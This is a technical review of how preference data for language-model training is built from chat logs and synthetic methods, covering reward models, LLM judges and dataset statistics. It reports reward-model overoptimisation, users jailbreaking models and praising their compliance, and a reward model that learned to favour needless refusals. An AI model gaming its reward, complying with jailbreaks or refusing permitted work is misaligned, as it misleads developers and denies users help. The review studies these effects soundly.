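WildFeedback beats UltraFeedback in 19 of the 24 comparisons. That is a good record, but Shi and colleagues overstate it when they write that WildFeedback wins consistently. Qwen 2 does worse with the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback on two measures, and three of the uncorrected AlpacaEval scores are also higher with UltraFeedback. Several of the wins are by a few tenths of a point, and the scores come without margins of error.

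The researchers also tested the models on 540 tasks from WildChat conversations kept out of training. GPT-4 rated LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback better than LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and worse in 38.8%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's wishes as a checklist, WildFeedback's share rose to 50.8%. The test gives WildFeedback an advantage because only its models had trained on tasks from the same source.

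None of these results shows that the users' complaints caused the improvement. WildFeedback's prompts come from real conversations and average 929 tokens, while UltraFeedback's average 159. Training on WildChat prompts might have helped just as much even if GPT-4 had never seen what the users disliked.

### What the complaint itself contributes

Liu, Zhang and Choi ran an experiment that separates the two effects. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write new answers to 20,000 random requests and to another 20,000 whose original answers had drawn complaints. It answered the second group twice, once given only the request and once also given the old answer and the complaint. They then trained Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B to imitate each set of answers, and tested the models on MT-Bench and on WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are on average over five times as long as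 MT-Bench's.

| Training data, from WildChat | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaint helped both models on the short questions and hurt both on the long ones, where Vicuna did worse than before training. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the complaint helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench and again hurt both models on WildBench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a better model.

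A second test by Liu, Zhang and Choi suggests why. They had a reward model compare GPT-4o mini's two answers to the same WildChat request. It preferred the answer written with the user's complaint in view 44% of the time when given both the request and the complaint, but 9% of the time when given the request alone. For example, the answer about Monday suits the tenant but is a strange reply to a request that never mentioned Monday. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that a model trained on such answers may learn to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following clear instructions, which are more common in WildBench.

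Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, report better results with a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction. They selected WildChat messages in which a user tried again with some feedback, had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revise the earlier answer using that feedback, and used DPO to train the same model to prefer the revision. They also had a model write a "persona" of up to five points on how each user likes to be answered, and added it to the instruction during training. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, they first replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama. The user therefore never saw the rejected answer in each pair, which was marked as bad because of the user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer. This makes the pairs more synthetic than those in WildFeedback's GPT-4 version.

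OpenAI's o3 model then played the part of each user and compared the new answers with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after. A control model, trained on answers that Llama had rewritten without seeing the feedback, won 46.3%. The feedback accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained, and the rest of the procedure for the other 14. The feedback made less difference on standard benchmarks, where the model trained with it scored 35.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.7% and 50.0 for the control.

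Much of the rest came from filtering. Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard revisions that scored below the original answer, and pairs whose rejected answer was short or very poor or whose scores were far apart. The filter raised the method's gain from 2.5 to 23.4 points with the simulated users and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard benchmarks. The remaining pairs therefore reflect the reward model's scores as well as the users' preferences.

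For first messages, which contain no feedback, Jin and colleagues had Llama write 64 answers and a reward model pick the best and worst based on the user's persona. The resulting model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, barely more than the 77.0% without personas. Personas made a clearer difference to how well answers matched a user's apparent tastes, raising the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%. However, the judge again relied on a model's summary of those tastes. Ten recruited people also preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time, but they weren't the users who had written the messages.

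Both methods use a model to separate feedback from other replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues avoid this step in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) by training directly on the user's next message. In their example, a user asks for a friendly email and then asks for 27 × 4, and the second message produces almost no training signal.

### Scoring one answer at a time

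A complaint concerns a single answer, so WildFeedback has to generate a second answer to make a pair. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model on individually graded answers. An open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorts each follow-up message into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral or unclear, positive engagement, and clear satisfaction. Dropping the neutral level leaves about 186,000 answers, graded from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

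For each answer, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the grade *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\log P(y>k) + \mathbb{1}(y\le k)\log\big(1-P(y>k)\big)\Big]$$

where the symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if not. The score is the expected grade:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is 2.2. If the user corrected an error, the true grade is 2 and the loss is 0.97. If the user wrote "Perfect, thanks", the true grade is 4 and the loss is 3.58, so training pushes the score up. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the grades without assuming that the steps between them are equal.

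Unlike scores from the Bradley–Terry model, the scores here have an absolute meaning. A score of 2.2, for example, means the user will probably find something to correct, so a developer could use one threshold to catch bad answers to any request. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 answers from WildChat, and their model distinguished well-received answers from badly received ones much better than reward models trained on pairs did. However, they first removed complaints that seemed to express a personal preference rather than a fault in the answer, so the test measures quality more than taste.

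The grades aren't purely human either. When a user's message is unclear, gpt-oss-120b can, under its instructions, use its own judgment to grade the answer as positive or as a rejection. Peng and colleagues also relabeled 12,310 neutral messages as positive because a nearby message on a similar subject was positive. By their figures, about 29% of the final grades are positive, compared with 6% of the clear reactions in their first sample. A new category for enthusiastic follow-up questions explains part of the increase, but they don't say how much comes from the model's own opinion of the answers.

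They compared WildReward with eight reward models from 2024, most of them trained on large sets of pairs. The table gives accuracy for the larger of WildReward's two versions, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test | WildReward | Best of the other eight | WildReward's place among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% | 8th |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% | 6th |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% | 2nd |
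| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% | 1st |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% | 1st |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% | 5th |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% | 4th |

WildReward does best when it must choose a correct answer over a wrong one that looks better. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about wrong answers even when they are long and well presented. WildReward is only average at predicting which answer people prefer, which is surprising for a model trained on users' reactions. When used to guide DPO, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.1% to 41.3%, while a rival reward model raised it to 37.9%.

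Logs also include far more people than a team of annotators does. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The set with more users produced the better reward model at every size they tried. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users who contributed a few messages each with 10 users who contributed many.

### Complaints about good answers and praise for bad ones

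Some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such cases among the two negative grades and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained the smaller version of WildReward without these corrections, its accuracy on requests that a model should refuse fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, because it had learned that refusals are bad answers. The corrections also led the model to sometimes favour needless refusals, which the paper discusses less. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right choice, its accuracy was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them.

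Refusals aren't the main reason users complain. Liu, Zhang and Choi found refusals in about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before complaints as before other messages. However, refusals affect the reward model more than their small number would suggest.

Praise can mislead too. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi read some of them and found that users tend to praise a model for complying when it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules (jailbreaking) and used praise to encourage it to go further. The requests before praise in that log also scored worst for quality, at 0.18 compared with 0.31 for random requests, on a scale where specific and demanding tasks score higher. In WildChat they scored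 slightly better than random ones, perhaps because some users were thanking the model for real help with a hard problem.

A developer who rewards praised answers and penalises the others will therefore reward some successful jailbreaks. Liu, Zhang and Choi tried this approach with a training method that doesn't need pairs. Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS-Chat-1M data and to 24.3 with WildChat data, but Mistral improved slightly or substantially.

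Models also misclassify messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o mini do the same. It put 55% of messages in the correct group (positive, negative or no feedback), and only 30% of those it labelled negative were negative. That is far below the 83% that Shi and colleagues report for the larger GPT-4o with different criteria. When asked only whether a message contained feedback, GPT-4o mini was right 42% of the time. Choosing the correct group also answers this question, so the score should have been at least 55%. The two results must come from different sets of messages or answers, so they are a rough guide at best.

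### How often users give feedback

Published estimates of how often users react to an answer range from about one in eight conversations to nearly every message late in a conversation, even though most of the estimates use data from WildChat.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Multi-turn conversations with a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction | 12.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-up messages with clear praise or criticism | 18% |
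| Jin and colleagues | User messages of any kind that try again with feedback | 26.5% |
| Jin and colleagues | The same, after the fifth turn | 83% |
| Liu, Zhang and Choi | Follow-up messages in 34 WildChat conversations with feedback of any kind | 92% |

The studies disagree partly because they use different units. First messages can't contain feedback and make up 27% of Jin and colleagues' total, so the 26.5% they report for all messages is equivalent to 36% of follow-ups. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in about 6% of follow-ups, if their total counts only users' messages. The studies' estimates of how many WildChat follow-ups are criticism or requests for changes are thus about 6%, 17%, 36% and 92%, though the last figure includes a little praise.

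Most of the remaining difference is a matter of definition. Peng and colleagues told their model to treat a message as neutral unless the evidence was strong. Jin and colleagues count "give me 20 more make them creative", from a user who may have been happy with the first 20 ideas, and a question about social class that follows one about the meaning of hoods. Their classifier receives only the user's first request and the later message, without the chatbot's answer, and predicts whether the later message is another attempt at the same task. That also explains the 83%. In a conversation of more than five turns, the user is usually still working on the same thing, so nearly every late message counts as another attempt. Liu, Zhang and Choi use the broadest definition, which includes any request for something the answer left out. Their sample of 34 conversations is also too small for a reliable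 percentage. Their published averages for one detection test imply that only a quarter of the messages in it contained feedback.

The lower figures are more useful for choosing rejected responses, because a request for 20 more ideas is weak evidence that the first 20 were bad. Praise is rare in the large counts. Peng and colleagues found it in 1% of follow-ups, and Jin and colleagues found it in 1.25% of all messages, noting that satisfied users often just leave. Logs therefore supply many rejected answers but few chosen ones, so a model has to write the chosen answer in most pairs.

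### Correcting for users who stay silent

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset over-represents dissatisfied users, because people comment more when something is wrong. Silence is hard to interpret, since it can mean an answer was perfect, useless or not worth a reply. Two papers from 2026 propose statistical corrections for this, using simpler signals than written messages.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a copy happens only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to act. If *p* is the probability that the user likes it and *t* is the probability that the user acts, the probability that an answer nobody copied was liked anyway is

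$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

Two answers might each have a 60% chance of being liked. One gives facts that people tend to paste into documents, so *t* is 0.8. The other belongs to a casual chat, where *t* is 0.1. If nobody copies them, the chance that the user liked the answer falls to 23% for the first but only to 57% for the second. A naive method would count both as disliked. Wang, Yang and colleagues train one model to estimate *p* and another to estimate *t*, then use the formula to count each uncopied answer as partly liked and partly disliked. On UltraFeedback, their reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 15% under the naive method.

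A log records only how often people copy an answer, which is *p* multiplied by *t*. A copying rate of 15% could mean that 60% of people like the answer and 25% of those copy it, or that 25% like it and 60% of those copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are already correct. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) identifies the same ambiguity in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and resolves it with outside information, including a rough estimate of how often users press the thumbs-up button. With this information, its estimates of a model's overall quality came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth. Both papers simulated missing feedback by hiding some of the labels in datasets that already had them, so the true answer was known. Neither correction has been tested on real users, who sometimes copy answers by accident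 or to show someone a bad one.

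## How is synthetic preference data made, and what does it simplify?

Preference pairs taken from chat logs keep a real user's request, but a model usually writes the better answer. Other methods give models more of the work, and in some datasets no person wrote or chose anything. The table lists four methods, starting with the one that replaces the least human work.

| Method | Who writes the instructions | Who chooses | What becomes simpler |
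|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels on collected prompts | People and models | An LLM judge | One judge replaces many people |
| AI labels guided by principles | Crowdworkers | A model applying a written rule | A page of text replaces thousands of separate judgements |
| Model-written prompts | A model | A judge, or nobody | Requests are complete and need no earlier conversation |
| Simulated annotator | Varies | A fixed reward function or model | The right answer is known by definition |

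### AI labels on collected prompts

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known dataset of the first kind, uses 63,967 instructions from six public collections. At most 20,000 of them, or 31%, are real users' prompts from ShareGPT. About as many come from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, whose instructions were written by language models. The rest are questions that test truthfulness and exercises from FLAN, a collection of language-processing tasks.

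For each instruction, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17. To make the answers more varied, they gave each model a different principle to follow, such as honesty. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family, so good and bad answers could share a style, which made it harder for a reward model to mistake style for quality. GPT-4 then read the four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave its reasons.

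Ranking the answers by the average of their four scores gives up to 383,802 pairs across the dataset. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, so about 11% of the possible pairs were presumably ties.

All these labels reflect one model's standard, so they can't show where people would disagree. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback matched people's choices in 66.8% of comparisons, averaged over four datasets of human preferences. GPT-4, which labeled UltraFeedback, may agree with people more often, since the reward model adds errors of its own.

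Production recipes now rely more on the model being trained. A typical one from 2025 starts with about a million conversations. The developer has the model generate five responses to each and adds any response already in the dataset. A panel of LLM judges scores the responses, and the highest-scoring one is labelled chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected. Ties go to the model's own responses, which keeps more of the data on-policy. For some tasks, another model then improves the chosen response. About 700,000 conversations remain after filtering for low scores, unwanted behaviour and excessive length.

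Keeping only the best and worst of five responses produces a larger gap in scores than drawing two at random. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average gap is 2.3 standard deviations instead of 1.1. Some of that gap is the judges' error, because a response is more likely to come first if the judges overrated it. The method also removes most close contests, which Arena deliberately seeks out.

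### Labels guided by written principles

A year before UltraFeedback, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model to label responses according to about ten written principles. The prompts came from crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful answers. A helpful model answered them, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. The resulting model then wrote two new responses to each prompt, and a model answered a multiple-choice question about which one better satisfied a principle. These AI labels covered only harmlessness. People still labelled responses for helpfulness, and the researchers trained one reward model on both sets of labels.

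Ten written principles are easier to understand than tens of thousands of separate labels, which nobody can summarise. Developers can also change a principle without paying for new labels. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss controversial subjects. To fix this, they used written principles to favour answers that explained why the model objected to a request.

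Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to ones trained on human labels for harmlessness. However, the researchers had told them to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which suited the new method. The principles were also less carefully considered than the word "constitution" suggests, since the researchers say they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc" way. And because a short rule can't cover everything, difficult cases depend on the model's own idea of harm.

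### Prompts written by a model

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template with a place for the user's message. If a researcher supplies only the template up to that place, the model writes a plausible user message, because it was trained on conversations in the same format. *Magpie* (2024) introduced this way of producing instructions, which needs no examples to start from. *ICON²* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses it. Its example instructions include a request for a quicksort program and a question about the model number of Xiaomi's latest phone. Each fully describes the task without further context.

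The prompts reflect the kinds of user requests the model learned from in training, which may differ from what a developer needs. *Magpie* reports weaker results on reasoning tasks and attributes them to the small share of reasoning instructions in its data, a shortage that an additional dataset made up for.

Banerjee and colleagues use personas in their synthetic prompts, which gives the researcher more control over the variety of prompts. One request might come from a nurse close to retirement and the next from a teenager learning the guitar. The researcher chooses the personas, but what the nurse asks still depends on how the model portrays nurses.

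Chen and colleagues also do without a judge. They give a model the same instructions twice, once with a system prompt that asks for a quality such as honesty and once with a prompt that asks for its opposite. They subtract one set of internal activations from the other and extract the main direction of the differences, *u*, at each layer. While the model writes a response, they shift its activations *z* along that direction:

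$$\hat z = z + \gamma u$$

A positive γ produces the chosen response and a negative γ produces the rejected one. The method therefore assigns the labels before generating the responses, and it needs only two responses per instruction. Whether the chosen response is better depends on how well the direction captures the quality.

### An annotator whose preference is known

Researchers know a simulated annotator's preference, so they can check whether a reward model trained on its labels has learned that preference or only a pattern that happened to match the labels.

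In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used synthetic preference data to study over-optimisation, in which a chatbot's answers get worse while its score from a reward model keeps rising. A "gold" reward model labelled the data in place of people. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of various sizes on those labels, trained a chatbot against each proxy, and tracked its score from the gold model as well.

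Write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the one in DPO. Setting the derivative, α − β − β log *d*, to zero gives a peak at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The score is back at its starting level at *d* = e<sup>α/β</sup>, about 2.7 times as far. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks 1.36 above its starting level at *d* = 2.7, and the whole gain has gone by *d* = 7.4. The proxy score meanwhile keeps rising, roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who looks only at the proxy gets no warning. Finding the peak with human annotators would take new judgements at every stage of training.

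*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length during training didn't prevent the decline in win rates, and smaller models relied more on length.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) discarded GPT-4's scores from UltraFeedback and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, choose between the responses in 89,625 pairs from 15,053 prompts. Their experiment also generated new responses, and relabelling everything meant that the same model judged both the old and the new.

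They trained five small preference models, each on a separate part of the data containing about 10,000 pairs. On unseen pairs, each model agreed with DeepSeek about 75% of the time. For the tenth of pairs on which the five models' predictions were closest together, their average prediction was wrong 8% of the time. For the tenth on which the predictions differed most, it was wrong 41% of the time. Disagreement between models can therefore help identify pairs that are worth having a person check.

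Formenti and colleagues caution that these errors are measured against DeepSeek's preferences, not human judgement, and that DeepSeek may have biases of its own. DeepSeek's preference is also known less exactly than a reward function's. To estimate how strongly it favoured a response, they had to query it 11 times and average the results.

### How LLM judges differ from people

Judges tend to reward length, which explains why some of the AlpacaEval scores for WildFeedback fell once corrected for it.

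A judge's bias towards its own answers is harder to measure, since a good model may prefer its answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared answers of similar quality. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.

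The researchers counted how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline. The baseline is how often the model picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written both answers. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from the baseline. Doubling the baseline estimates how often the model's choice was consistent, because either answer in a pair can be the given one. The column shows the remainder, which is how often the choice changed with the order or was unusable.

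| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference, in points | Inconsistent when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 32% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 99% |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, but nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Llama 3.2 3B appears free of self-preference only because it almost never made the same choice twice. These pairs are a severe test of position bias because order matters most when little else distinguishes the answers.

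Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having biased judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. One weakness of the study is that two language models decided which answers were equal in quality, so any preference they share counts as quality. Three experts also grouped by quality a set of answers selected to be hard to tell apart, and their groups matched the models' classification for 79.8% of pairs.

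UltraFeedback is exposed to this bias because GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 models that wrote answers. Four models were drawn for each prompt, so GPT-4 probably scored its own answer for about 24% of the prompts.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared AI preferences with the behaviour of real users on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions and ranked the answers to each question by votes. For a smaller test, they chose four answers per question, ranging from the least to the most popular, and had language models rank them. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model reproduced the users' order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it did no better than chance. ChatGPT scored −0.13, DeepSeek −0.08, Llama about zero and Claude 0.18. All four picked the most popular answer less often than the 25% expected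 from guessing.

When the researchers asked models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, votes were more strongly associated with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and weakly with less explicit reasoning.

Votes measure preference imperfectly because they also depend on timing, the author's reputation and how the site ranks answers. In a separate test, 100 people compared AI answers with matching ones from the sites. They preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of 134 pairs, although they judged it less human-like in 93.3%. An LLM judge that rates explicit reasoning highly may therefore predict reasonably well which of two answers a person would choose, even if it poorly predicts which answers become popular on a public site.

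### Constraints that a program can check

A developer can avoid relying on a judge's taste by asking for things a program can verify, such as three paragraphs or a required word. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes having a language model write a separate checking function for each constraint. A model also writes six test cases, and the function must run and score above 80% on them, which means getting at least five right. A response counts as positive only if it passes every check, so errors can accumulate. If three functions were each right five times in six, independently of one another, all three would be right only 58% of the time.

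Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, used such constraints to find out what makes a pair useful for training. They generated 48,000 prompts from combinations of 23 kinds of checkable constraint. Automatic scoring let them vary the quality of the chosen and rejected responses deliberately, which is difficult when quality is a matter of opinion. They varied three properties:

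| Property | Finding |
|---|---|
| Whether both responses begin with the same text | A shared opening gave small but consistent gains and more stable training |
| How far apart the responses are in quality | Large gaps generally worked better than small ones, but a mixture was often best |
| How difficult the prompts are | Moderately difficult prompts carried over better to other tasks, including harder ones |

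The second finding supports pairing the best response with the worst, but it also suggests that developers lose something by discarding all the close pairs.

These results concern only what a program can measure. An email to a landlord can have three paragraphs and contain the word "boiler" but still fail to ask for a repair. *VerIF* (2025) describes a dataset of 22,000 instructions with constraints. Length and keywords account for 22.3% of the constraints, and the other 77.7% concern format, content and style, which are harder to check with code. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) took about 5,000 prompts from that dataset and extracted 8,887 checkable constraints, of which 31% required particular text and 22% set the number of paragraphs. The paper concludes that meaning and quality still need other kinds of scoring.

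### Using controlled pairs to find causes

In ordinary preference data, a chosen response may be longer, clearer and more favourable to immigration than the rejected one. If the trained model then becomes more favourable to immigration, it is hard to tell which difference caused this. Researchers can find out by controlling how the two responses differ.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when training changes the values a model expresses. They turned prompts from PRISM into 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

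Bhatia and colleagues first trained models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used DPO, PPO (a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model) and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That fits most of their figures for UltraFeedback, but on climate change the probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. They attribute the generally small changes to the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets, which differ mostly in style and seldom in the position they take.

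To test this, they took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets and had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B write two responses to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive response as the chosen one throughout the first run, then reversed every label for the second. Because the prompts and responses were the same in both runs, any systematic difference between the resulting models must come from the labels.

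When the labels favoured support for immigration, a position a Llama 3 model already leaned towards, DPO raised the probability of support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. When the labels favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way, and opposition didn't become its main position. PPO barely moved the model in either direction, with changes of 0 and −2 points, because it penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The experiment shows that preference training can change a model's values if the pairs contrast them clearly, but the size of the change depends on the method and on where the model starts.

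The model's starting point for preference training comes from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it learns to imitate example responses. Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on WildChat conversations raised its probability of answering neutrally on immigration by 38 points, and that probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The examples differed in the same way, with 72.3% of the relevant ones neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca. Real users wrote WildChat's prompts, but Bhatia and colleagues attribute its neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

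## What do real users' instructions contain that written-to-order ones lack?

Researchers who build preference data from chat logs expect real users' instructions to be longer, more varied and harder to answer than ones written to order. The published figures only partly support this, and some of them also measure things besides what users wrote.

### Length, turns and languages

Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with five other collections. They counted the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) in each user message and used OpenAI's moderation tool to find toxic messages.

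| Collection | Who wrote the instructions | Tokens per user message | Turns per conversation | English | User messages flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | 296 | 2.5 | 53% | 6.05% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a demonstration and comparison site | 70 | 2.0 | 78% | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared their chats | 94 | 3.5 | 92% | 0.16% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers, to order | 33 | 2.3 | 56% | 0.53% |
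| Dolly | Experts, to order | 110 | 1.0 | All | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 1.0 | All | 0.01% |

Length doesn't separate real instructions from written-to-order ones. WildChat's messages are by far the longest on average, but Dolly's experts wrote longer prompts on average than ShareGPT or LMSYS-Chat-1M users. WildChat's standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, over five times its average, so a small number of very long messages must be raising the average above the length of a typical message. The number of turns and the choice of language don't separate the two groups either. Open Assistant's volunteers held conversations with slightly more turns than LMSYS's users, and they used English about as often as WildChat's users.

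Toxic messages are the clearest difference, though the figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations. ShareGPT has few of them, presumably because people chose which chats to post. The moderation tool also misses many toxic messages. A second tool flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, but both tools flagged only 3.73%, and when Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. Toxic messages aren't unique to real users, however. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write hostile prompts for HH-RLHF to try to provoke harmful answers.

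Shi and colleagues count 929 tokens per prompt in WildFeedback, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback, 168 in Open Assistant and 186 in HH-RLHF. But WildFeedback's prompts include any earlier conversation, with ChatGPT's answers. At WildChat's average lengths, one earlier exchange adds about 740 tokens to a 296-token request. Open Assistant's 168 tokens per prompt are inflated in the same way, as another count gives 33 tokens per message.

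Shi and colleagues also list 713 tokens for HelpSteer2, the forerunner of HelpSteer3, apparently mistaking characters for tokens. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the average as 712.6 characters, or roughly 180 tokens of English. Over 95% of those prompts came from ShareGPT, so this dataset of real users' instructions has prompts about as long as UltraFeedback's. *HelpSteer* (2023), which introduced the first dataset in the series, describes prompts produced for the purpose, many with a text to summarise or search. These average 2,492 characters, so instructions written to order can be long too.

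### Topics and variety

Estimates of what people ask about depend heavily on the categories used. Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on 1,000 WildChat conversations and put 61.9% under "assisting or creative writing" and 6.7% under coding. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses 30 narrower categories on the larger WildChat release. Among people active on ten days or fewer, 21.6% of conversations were creative writing and 14.5% were programming. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, allowed several labels per conversation and found that 77.4% involved generating content and 45.3% touched on technology. These figures don't contradict one another, but comparing datasets means little unless the same classifier labelled both.

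LMArena's data also don't show that its prompts are harder than written-to-order ones. In its July 2025 release, LMArena classed about a third of recent prompts as hard, but there is no matching figure for a written-to-order collection. The prompts covered over 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. A model assigns these tags, and LMArena had tested candidates for that job against labels from four other models, counting a label as correct if two of the four agreed on it.

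Jin and colleagues tried to measure variety directly. They took 500 examples from each of three datasets and used an OpenAI model to turn each request, with its context, into a vector *e* that represents its meaning. They then averaged the cosine distance over all 124,750 pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

A score of 0 means all the requests are the same, and a score close to 1 means they are unrelated. WildChat scored 0.865, HelpSteer2 0.848 and HH-RLHF 0.751. Jin and colleagues conclude that real interactions are more diverse than existing preference datasets, but nearly all of HelpSteer2's prompts also come from real users. Its makers had removed code and non-English prompts and sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics. Only the comparison with HH-RLHF is between real instructions and ones written to order.

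An average distance is also a poor measure of repetition. Ten prompts with nothing in common, copied 50 times each, would score 0.90, higher than WildChat. Copies are common in chat logs because many people paste the same template. Jin and colleagues first removed one such template, for writing image prompts, along with anyone who had more than 100 conversations. When Suh and Chang removed duplicates, templates and text found in more than one collection, WildChat lost 40% of its English conversations and LMSYS-Chat-1M lost 46%, compared with 14% for HH-RLHF. Raw logs are therefore more repetitive than the crowdworkers' data, even if they cover more subjects.

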